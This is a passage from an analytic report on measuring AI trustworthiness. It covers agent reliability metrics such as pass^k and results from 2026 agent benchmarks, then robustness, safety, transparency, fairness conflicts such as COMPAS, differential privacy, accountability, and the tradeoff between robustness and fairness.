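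A tester can estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. For a task with c successes in n runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimate as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate is 60%. The tester then averages the estimates across tasks. The method in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also estimates a success rate for each task before averaging.

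The formula assumes that earlier attempts do not affect later ones. If an agent has already emailed a candidate, the tester must reset the mailbox before a second attempt is fair. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, adds that pass^k predicts fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent for a given task and the set-up stays fixed. The set-up does not stay fixed if a vendor updates its model every month.

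### When failures are correlated

The 43% figure for eight successes in a row also assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. If it instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its average is still 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. In general, if p is the success rate on a task and k > 1 is the number of attempts, the average of pᵏ across tasks is at least the kth power of the average p, and the two are equal only when p is the same for every task.

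Real agents fall between these extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran current models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. The fourth column below is the one-run figure raised to the eighth power, and the other figures are the benchmark's own.

| Model | One run | All eight runs | All eight, if failures were independent | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% | 87% |
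| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 0.1% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 7% | under 0.1% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | under 0.1% | 44% |

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded every time on 44% of the tasks and never on 13%, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. The ranking of models also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra had a higher average success rate on a single run than Gemini 3.8 Flash (40% against 28%), but a lower rate of success on all eight runs (7% against 18%). A firm that compared only the averages would pick the model less likely to do the same job properly eight times.

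If a firm can tell which tasks cause concentrated failures, it can manage them more easily by giving those tasks to people. But concentrated failures also make backups less effective. If two programs each miss 10% of forged invoices and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss the same ones, the second program adds nothing. Avizienis and colleagues call failures that arise from similar errors common-mode failures. They note that running identical copies protects against broken hardware, because parts tend to break separately, but not against solid design faults, which every copy shares. Protecting against those faults requires versions designed by separate teams. The same reasoning applies to a job market in which most employers buy the same hiring software, because those employers would all reject an applicant whose CV it misreads.

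### Measurements of AI agents in 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a Princeton group, is the broadest study of agent reliability so far. It argues that R(t) alone is unsuitable because the classical definition needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions, and agents have none of these. An agent may, for example, reach the right result by an unsafe route. The group instead used four qualities that recur in the standards for aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It calls these four together "reliability", a broader meaning than the one in this report.

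They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA, a set of 165 general research tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks were excluded because other researchers had found mistakes in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, with random word choice switched off where the provider allowed it. They also reworded every task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of data, and asked the agents how confident they were.

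The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. In five runs, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, with safety kept separate.

The 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range in accuracy from 17% to 80%, but in overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved a little on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways and vary between them.

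This gap is partly due to how the group built the score. Five failures out of five also score 1 for consistency, so an agent that goes from always failing a task to always completing it gets the same consistency score. The tracker's least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, and the most accurate scored 0.85. The lowest score, 0.55, belonged to an agent that succeeded about half the time. The group chose this design so that gains in accuracy would not automatically count as gains in reliability. That is a reasonable way to check whether accuracy figures hide inconsistency, but an airline would much rather have an agent that always succeeds than one that always fails, and pass^k records that difference.

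The formula in the group's first version gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, and agents could find the GAIA answers in a file or in copies on the web. The group fixed the formula and closed the routes to the answers that it had found. The overall trend remained, and on GAIA two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Later measurements with pass^k show larger gains on some kinds of work. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 29 game-building tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed nine tasks at least once but only one every time, while GPT-6 Astra completed 18 at least once and ten every time. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, on diagnosing faults in computer systems, and Sol's main advantage was stability. The share of cases solved at least once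 in three runs was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in some runs and missed in others was 7–8%, compared with about a third for Luna.

However, the gains are uneven. In the auditing results above, GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one run and worse on eight. In one of the two settings in *Bank-World*, models attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. Sol completed eight tasks on every attempt, while a Gemini model completed 19 at least once but none on every attempt. On 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 42% at least once in three attempts and 35% all three times, so most of its failures were on tasks it never completed. These results support the Princeton finding as a warning that accuracy does not guarantee reliability, but they give less support to a forecast that reliability will keep lagging.

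In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider two objections to their own argument. The first is that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The second is that reliability would be a minor concern if an agent were accurate enough, but for unsupervised work with high stakes they put the required accuracy at between 99.9% and 99.999%.

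Two other studies examined why the same agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails on another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Removing the randomness in how a model chooses words made two of three smaller models more reliable and one less reliable.

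Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to specify what counted as success, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the apparent unreliability therefore came from unclear instructions. Engineers cannot remove that part alone, because someone has to decide what the task is.

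*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that agents usually called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87) but were less consistent in the inputs they gave those tools (0.69). The Princeton group found more variation in the order of actions, possibly because web research gives an agent more freedom than a fixed set of tools does. Inputs can matter more than order, since an agent that processes a refund in the correct sequence may still refund the wrong amount.

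### Robustness

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers and concluded that the notion is "ill-defined", because different branches of machine learning use it differently. They found two main uses, one for deliberate attacks and one for natural changes such as poor lighting in a photograph, and each has its own measure.

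For attacks, the usual measure is the worst-case loss. Let f be the system, x an input, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The tester looks for the small change δ that does the most damage:

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

and averages the result over many inputs. Ordinary testing uses only δ = 0. The tester also has to choose what "no larger than" means. The L₀ distance counts how many parts of the input changed, L₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one part.

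The worst change to an input can have a much larger effect than a typical one. Suppose hiring software adds up 1,000 features of a CV, each with a weight of 0.01, and shortlists anyone who scores above a threshold. If every feature randomly moves up or down by 0.05, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.016. An attacker who raises all 1,000 features by 0.05 moves it by 0.5, about thirty times as far. Thousands of random tests would be very unlikely to include that change.

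Average accuracy gives no sign of this weakness. Two programs might both classify 90% of test CVs correctly, one with every score far from the threshold and the other with every score just beside it, and only the second would be easy to fool. Nor does the average show what will happen when conditions change. If 2% of the test CVs use a new template and the software gets all of them wrong, its accuracy drops by only two percentage points. Once everyone adopts the template, the software is useless. (An average can also hide different error rates for different groups of applicants.)

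Finding the worst case is usually difficult. A successful attack proves that a system is weak, but a failed attack may only have been a poor one. Certified robustness avoids this problem by guaranteeing mathematically that the classification will not change for any input within a set distance of the original. The guarantee's value depends on how distance is measured, and none of the standard measures fits text well. Hidden white text can add thousands of characters to a CV without changing how the page looks to a reader. Deleting the word "not" changes only three characters but reverses the meaning, so the output should change.

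For natural changes, the tester can run the system under the new conditions and compare the results with normal ones. The Princeton group divided accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones and capped the result at 1. Thirteen of the 15 agents in the tracker scored above 0.9 when tools such as databases failed at random. Rewording the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", reduced accuracy more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the look of the desktop in two of three runs, and the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every time fell from 61% to 56%.

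The ratio also has weaknesses. An agent that stays at 20% accuracy scores a perfect 1, higher than the 0.95 scored by an agent that falls from 80% to 76%. If rewording breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, the ratio does not change. Above all, the test covers only the changes the tester thought of. The Princeton researchers say their own tests left out some common disruptions, including new versions of the software an agent connects to. The 2004 definition of robustness is useful here because it concerns a specific class of faults, so an engineer has to say what the system is robust to.

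### Safety

To assess the risk of harm from a system, engineers list the hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and then estimate how likely each is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The simplest summary multiplies the two and adds up the results:

risk = sum over all hazards of (probability × severity)

Many industries also set a separate limit on the failure rate for each level of severity, with the strictest limit for the worst failures. In aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours.

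A system can have either safety or reliability without the other. A factory saw might have a sensor that stops the blade when a hand comes near. If the sensor is too sensitive and stops the blade 40 times in an eight-hour shift with no hand nearby, the saw is safe but unreliable. It injures nobody, but its failure rate is five an hour, and by the formula for R(t), its chance of running for an hour without a stop is exp(−5), or less than 1%. If the owner removes the sensor, the saw may run for months without a stop, which makes it highly reliable but unsafe, because anyone who slips may lose a finger.

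Avizienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Stopping is a minor failure for a saw, but a ventilator that stops can kill a patient. They also note that availability and safety can conflict, so designers have to trade one for the other. This trade-off can go wrong in use, because a sensor that interrupts work 40 times a day gives workers a reason to disconnect it. Similarly, hiring software that passes every unfamiliar CV to a recruiter protects applicants only while the recruiter has time to read them.

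Rare harms are hard to measure by testing. If a system gets through n independent trials without an accident, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a billion hours, she would need three billion hours without an accident. The Princeton group's customer-service test had 26 tasks with five basic runs each, or 130 runs per agent. Even if an agent caused no harm in any run, its true rate of harm could be about 2%, or somewhat higher because the runs repeat the same tasks. Engineers who need very low rates therefore combine the estimated failure rates of separate parts, which works only if the parts fail independently. They also look at how carefully a team developed the system. In 2004 Avizienis and colleagues reported that engineers thought calculating a system's safety with respect to accidental design faults was either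 infeasible or would produce results that meant little.

The Princeton safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where the probability is the share of tasks with a violation. A language model checks the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. Recent models broke rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

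The severity scale assigns weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so destroying a database counts as only four times as bad as a minor mistake. By contrast, Avizienis and colleagues define a catastrophic failure as one whose cost is "orders of magnitude" greater than the benefit of the service, or beyond comparison with it. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that makes a trivial slip in 4%. Because averaging can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score and treat any decline in it as a separate warning. The individual severity ratings would be more useful to a buyer than the safety score calculated from them.

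The meaning of safety depends largely on what counts as harm, as it does in the definitions from NIST and Amazon. The Princeton group limits safety to the consequences of failures in legitimate tasks, and excludes deliberate attacks and whether the agent has the right goals. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) uses "safety" for everything from preventing breakdowns to keeping decisions in line with ethical and legal standards.

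The thesis also develops safety shields, which check what a self-driving car is about to do and step in if the action could lead to a collision. Instead of waiting to count rare accidents, a designer can use a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings to prove what the shield prevents. The proof applies only under the model's assumptions, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who moves faster than the model allows.

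### Transparency

People use "transparency" for very different kinds of information about a system, as the counts of published guidelines showed. Three of these kinds matter most for testing, and a tester would check each one differently.

| Kind of information | Example | A possible test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A record of the training data, test results and known limits | Compare the record with the system and its logs | A complete and accurate record may leave out what the reader needs |
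| Explanation of a single output | A note that a two-year gap in employment lowered the score | Remove the gap from the CV and score it again | The gap may matter only in combination with something else |
| Insight into internal workings | Evidence that one part of the model responds to an applicant's age | Suppress that part and see whether scores change | Other parts may carry the same information |

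Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee the others. A vendor can publish extensive documentation about its hiring software and still be unable to say why it rejected a particular applicant. It can also give a fluent reason for every rejection without knowing whether the reason is true. Tocchetti and colleagues describe two ways to make a model's workings understandable: building a model that people can follow from the start, or applying a method afterwards to explain a model they cannot follow.

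The engineer and the people the system affects can use the same information for different purposes. Suppose the explanation of a rejection mentions a two-year employment gap that the applicant never had. The engineer learns that the software misreads dates in the new template and can fix the fault, while the applicant learns that she has grounds to appeal. The EU expert group's guidelines, as Cano Córdoba summarises them, call for both traceability, which mainly helps whoever investigates a decision, and explanations suited to the people who receive them.

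This double use makes transparency harder to score than the other three properties. A failure rate is the same number whoever reads it, but an explanation that is clear to an engineer may mean nothing to an applicant. Accuracy and clarity also don't always go together. A list of 1,000 weights may describe exactly how the software reached a score without helping anyone, while "we found candidates with more relevant experience" is easy to understand but may be false. A tester who asks applicants whether they found an explanation helpful will give the false one a high mark. She has to test separately whether the explanation matches the software and whether people can use it, and there is no agreed way to combine the two results.

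Disclosing more information can also have drawbacks. Details of how the software weighs each feature would help an honest applicant understand her score, but they would also help a dishonest one choose which features to fake. Tocchetti and colleagues note that researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. They also describe research on whether explanations are robust. If two almost identical CVs get the same score but very different explanations, there is little reason to trust either explanation.

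A system's own estimate of whether its output is right is easy to score. The Princeton group counts this estimate as part of reliability, under predictability, but it is also something a user can learn about a single result. The group asked each agent to rate its confidence after a task, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well confidence matches results on average, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

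An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence after every task, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't show which results to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, and in the tracker it ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80%, scored 0.54, so its confidence gave users almost no help in finding the 20% of results that were wrong.

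The researchers relied on the agents' own confidence ratings partly because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models without showing outsiders the internal calculations. Those calculations might have given a better estimate.

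## Fairness, privacy and accountability as engineering requirements

A team that builds hiring software can write a fairness requirement as exactly as a reliability requirement. If the software must shortlist older and younger applicants at rates within two percentage points of each other, an engineer can test that quickly. Privacy has a mathematical definition as exact as the formula for reliability, R(t). An organisation can also write down what accountability requires, mostly as duties for its staff. Each specification captures only part of the concern, however, and somebody has to make the harder decision about whether that part is enough.

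### Three measures of fairness

Suppose every applicant either would or would not do the job well, and the software either shortlists or rejects her. Four rates then describe how it treats a group of applicants:

- The base rate is the share of the group who would do the job well.
- Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who would do it well.
- The miss rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the software rejects.
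- The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it shortlists.

Researchers have built many fairness measures from rates like these. The table gives three of the best known.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Complaint when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants shortlisted | "Hardly anyone my age gets an interview" |
| Equalised odds | The miss rate and the false positive rate | "Good applicants my age get rejected more often than good younger ones" |
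| Predictive parity | Precision | "A place on the shortlist means less for one group than for the other" |

In 2016 two of these measures gave opposite results for COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the program had predictive parity, since a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both findings with records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. She also proved that no program could have satisfied both criteria there, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

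### Why the measures conflict

The proof needs one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, v the precision and m the miss rate. A share p × (1 − m) of the group is both suitable and shortlisted. For each of these applicants, the shortlist also contains (1 − v)/v unsuitable ones. Dividing the unsuitable applicants on the shortlist by all the unsuitable applicants in the group, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

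false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If software has the same precision and miss rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them must differ. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and the software has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
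| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| All unsuitable applicants | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of the group shortlisted | 50% | 20% |

This software has predictive parity but fails equalised odds, because an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get through as one from group B. It also fails demographic parity.

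Retraining the software can shift the inequality but can't remove it. To cut group A's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision, the software would have to miss 80% of the suitable applicants in group A. If it could cut that rate to 5% without missing any more suitable applicants, precision would rise to 94% for group A but stay at 80% for group B. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that giving both groups the same precision and false positive rate would raise the miss rate for black defendants to about 70%.

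The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the software never shortlists an unsuitable applicant. It also shrinks as the base rates get closer. With the base rates from Broward County and the same precision and miss rate as in the table, the false positive rates would be about 21% and 13%. The theorem rules out exact equality, but few employers or courts need that. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting criteria once the testers allowed small differences between groups.

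Demographic parity has a different drawback. Dai and Xiao cite a proof that it makes the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 30 percentage points in the example. If the software shortlisted 35% of each group, it would have to reject at least 150 suitable people in group A and accept at least 150 unsuitable ones in group B. Equalised odds, by contrast, often reduces accuracy very little in practice.

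### Choosing between the measures

The equation shows that an organisation must give something up, but the choice of what to give up depends on how each kind of error affects people. In CV screening, a false positive means the employer holds an unnecessary interview, while a false negative ends an applicant's chances. In a criminal court, a false positive may keep someone in jail. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use these two cases in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* to argue that the choice of measure must depend on the social setting. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

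Dai and Xiao argue that conflicting fairness measures reflect real disagreement about what is fair, so dropping one excludes the people whose view it reflects. They recommend reporting all the measures and setting a tolerance for each. That is good advice for an audit, but the firm can install only one version of the software, and when the tolerances conflict, somebody has to decide which one to relax.

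The base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova points out that police records show only whom the police caught, not everyone who reoffended, and that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics she cites. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, a fairness test based on these records will mislead. An employer's records are also incomplete, because the firm never learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

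### Differential privacy

Privacy is a human-centred concern, yet part of it has a precise technical definition. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a promise to each person in a dataset: whatever the data's owner publishes will be almost equally likely whether or not the dataset includes her record. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into an output, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

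P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the odds of any result. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit, and is zero in the strictest version.

Suppose a recruiting firm wants to publish how many applicants over 50 it rejected last year. Someone who already knew the outcome for every applicant but one could work out the last from the exact figure. The firm can prevent this by adding a random number, positive or negative, with an average size of 1/ε. (The number has to come from a particular bell-like curve with a sharp peak, the Laplace distribution.)

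| ε | Average size of the random number | Most that one person's record can multiply the chance of any result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 22,000 |

At ε = 0.1, the published count reveals almost nothing about any one applicant but is less accurate. Raising ε to 10 makes the count nearly exact but leaves almost no guarantee of privacy. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, which is rare in security. Privacy losses add up, so ten such counts at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1.

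People can check whether a procedure is differentially private without agreeing on values, which they can't do for privacy as a whole. They can agree on whether it satisfies ε = 1 even if they disagree about whether 1 is low enough.

The formula leaves out much of privacy, including whether applicants agreed to the use of their CVs and whether the firm needed to collect so much about them. It also does not prevent harmful conclusions about groups. If the published figures suggest that people over 50 interview badly, an employer may reject a 55-year-old whose record was never in the data.

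Somebody also has to decide what counts as one record for a privacy guarantee. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a way to add calibrated randomness to preference training, in which a language model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The method has a formal guarantee and gives results comparable to those of ordinary training. But the guarantee covers single records, and the paper leaves protection of a whole user to future work. If one person supplied 20 records, each protected at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for that person would weaken to ε = 2.

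### Accountability as a set of duties

Accountability has no equivalent of ε. A software team can build features that support it, but each feature needs somebody to act on it.

| Part of accountability | What the software can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a decision | Record the CV, the score and the version of the model | Keep the records and let investigators see them |
| Hearing an appeal | Send a disputed rejection to a reviewer | Employ a reviewer with the time and authority to overturn it |
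| Correcting a fault | Score the affected CVs again | Tell the other applicants whom the fault affected |
| Paying for harm | Nothing | Settle whether the vendor or the employer is liable |

The duties in the last column can be as precise as software requirements. For example, "A manager must answer every appeal within ten working days" is easy to check, but by inspecting the firm's correspondence instead of its software.

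*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025), which Dignum co-wrote, develops this point, arguing that preventing harm requires structures of responsibility and accountability that span many people and organisations, who must keep coordinating. It divides a system into four levels: algorithmic, operational, organisational and institutional. If a job website learns from biased records and shows a woman fewer suitable vacancies, she may want an explanation from a caseworker, a way to complain to the website, and a law to base a claim on, all of which lie outside the algorithm.

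The four levels make Dignum's long chain of responsibility easier to use, since an organisation can name who is responsible for what at each level. De Troya and colleagues tried their approach on the tender documents for a system that recommends jobs to users of a public employment service. Tender documents are a sensible choice because a public body can still write duties into the contract before anyone builds the software.

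### Five abstraction errors

Selbst and colleagues think that fairness, too, depends on more than the software. Computer scientists routinely use abstraction to make large programs manageable: they describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. But the paper argues that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment, so treating them as properties of a tool is an error. It describes five ways of making this error.

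A fairness analysis falls into the framing trap when it leaves out people whose actions affect the result. A program that advises judges on bail may come with a guarantee about racial disparity, but the guarantee assumes that judges follow the advice, and many follow it only some of the time. Similarly, hiring software might shortlist 30% of older and 30% of younger applicants, after which the recruiter drops a third of the older ones. Tested alone, the software satisfies demographic parity, but the final shortlist includes 20% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones.

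Programmers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a solution in a setting with different needs. They learn early to value code that works anywhere, and some researchers have designed a "fair" wrapper to fit around any classifier. But even two courts in different places may have different concerns about fairness.

In the formalism trap, a formula replaces a concept that people also define through procedures, context and political argument. For example, a guideline in American employment law treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. In the earlier example, group B's rate of 20% is 40% of group A's. In law, however, this comparison is only the first step. The employer may then show that the test is related to the job, and the applicant may respond that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory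 alternative. Software that only enforced the 80% rule would skip both later steps.

The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the people who use it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. A tool can also change an institution's goals. Punishment has several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only dangerousness. Judges may then give dangerousness more weight because it has been quantified.

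Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that some technology must be the answer. A team that starts with a model and gradually adds context never asks whether to build the model at all, which is the trade union's question about hiring software. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, also notes that humanities scholars call for "ethical refusal" in some cases.

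A defender of technical measures could reply that an engineer has to draw the boundary somewhere, and that a model of the whole justice system would be useless. Selbst and colleagues largely agree, and recommend a boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as the software and the recruiter who reads its list. Under their argument, testing the software alone is still useful because it can reveal unfairness, although passing the test does not establish that the hiring is fair. If the software misses twice as many suitable older applicants as younger ones, the employer has a problem to investigate whatever the recruiter does.

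### When the metrics themselves fail

A metric can be faulty even within a narrow boundary. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their studies of fairness metrics for recommender systems, which suggest jobs, films or scientific papers to users. Researchers have used more than 30 such metrics. Some crash on certain inputs because they divide by zero. Others cannot produce scores across their whole nominal range. For example, if a metric nominally runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) but can only produce scores between 0.3 and 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks middling but is two thirds of the way from the fairest possible result to the least fair.

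Some fairness metrics stay close to zero almost regardless of how fair the system is, which makes any system look fair. Others duplicate existing metrics. A system can also treat groups equally on average while treating individuals within them very differently, so a group metric can't replace an individual one.

Rampisela and colleagues repaired several of the metrics and published the code. They also suggest five questions for anyone proposing a new metric: which inputs make the calculation invalid, what range the metric has, which inputs produce its highest and lowest scores, how sensitive it is to changes, and whether it repeats an existing metric. An engineer would ask much the same about a new thermometer, but people had used some fairness metrics without asking these questions.

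Even a sound metric can be unreliable when a group is small. If only five suitable applicants over 60 apply, each decision changes that group's miss rate by 20 percentage points. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) found similar jumps in accuracy, precision and recall (one minus the miss rate), and warns that they can hide or exaggerate differences between groups.

For language models, the choice of test also matters. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared contrived tests of bias with more realistic tasks and found that results for different realistic uses were largely uncorrelated. A low bias score in one use is therefore poor evidence of low bias in another, which is an example of the portability trap. *Position* (2026), a paper on models that generate text or images, adds that two teams can both report progress on fairness using measures so different that their results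 cannot be combined. It proposes that developers publish the scoring method, the raters and the number of samples with every result.

Better disclosure would not help if the metric measured the wrong thing. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), researchers often choose a measure without first specifying what unfairness means in a particular setting. This is harder to fix than division by zero, because people have to agree on that meaning.

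### How an average hides a group

Technical and human-centred concerns also depend on each other. Suppose a model is 98% accurate for nine tenths of its users and 88% accurate for the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 88% = 97%

This model would meet a requirement of 97% accuracy, although its error rate is six times as high for the smaller group (12% against 2%). The average also gives the team little reason to fix the problem, because a one-point improvement in accuracy for the larger group raises overall accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with only 0.1 for the smaller group.

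An engineer could discover the gap by reporting accuracy for each group, but somebody first has to decide which groups to report, and that decision is human-centred. The engineer also needs enough data from each group. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain about 100 from the smaller group, so the margin of error on that group's 12% error rate would be about six percentage points.

Fairness in turn depends on technical quality. Software that picked 30% of applicants at random would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, because it would accept 30% of both suitable and unsuitable applicants in every group. It would be useless for selection, however, because it couldn't distinguish between them. A fairness requirement therefore needs to be paired with an accuracy requirement that applies to each group.

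### Robustness and unequal accuracy

A change that improves a model on one concern sometimes makes it worse on another. Much of the early evidence came from adversarial training, which makes a model more robust to attacks. The developer repeatedly finds the small change to each training example that most increases the model's error, and trains the model on the altered examples.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes of equal size. The table shows their models' accuracy on the "automobile" and "cat" classes.

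| Training | Automobile, normal | Cat, normal | Automobile, attacked | Cat, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 93% | 65% | 67% | 17% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on attacked pictures of both cars and cats, though far more for cars. On normal pictures, it lowered accuracy by five percentage points for cars and 24 for cats. The loss on normal pictures is the stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because the added protection reduced accuracy much more for cats than for cars.

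To explain the result, Xu and colleagues analysed a simple case with two classes, one of which is more spread out and so harder to classify. A model that has to withstand attacks places the boundary closer to the harder class, so it makes fewer mistakes on the easy class and more on the hard one, even when nobody attacks. They also proposed a training method that limits how much worse than average the model can perform on any class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar gaps between classes across many datasets and types of model, but the method it tested for reducing them lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

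Xu and colleagues suggest that a face recognition system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it because they concern cats and cars rather than groups of people.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined the guaranteed robustness of each class in 22 robust image models. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. Two of the five ImageNet models had positive average scores but no guaranteed robustness for at least one of the 1,000 classes. The paper concludes that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally.

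That conclusion depends on the measure. It is based on the gap between the best and worst class, and a model that is weak on everything can't have a large gap. Shah and colleagues also calculated a version of the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that expresses differences relative to the average. On that measure the pattern reverses. The five most robust CIFAR-10 models had coefficients from 0.11 to 0.14, and the other twelve from 0.18 to 0.33. Each of those five also protected its weakest class better than any of the others did. An engineer who chose the model with the smallest gap would therefore get one that protects every class badly, instead of one of the five that best protect the weakest class.

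### Side effects of preference training

Companies use preference training to make language models more helpful and less harmful. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether preference training also improves other qualities people associate with trustworthy AI. They trained four open models, with up to seven billion parameters, on a public dataset of people's preferences between answers.

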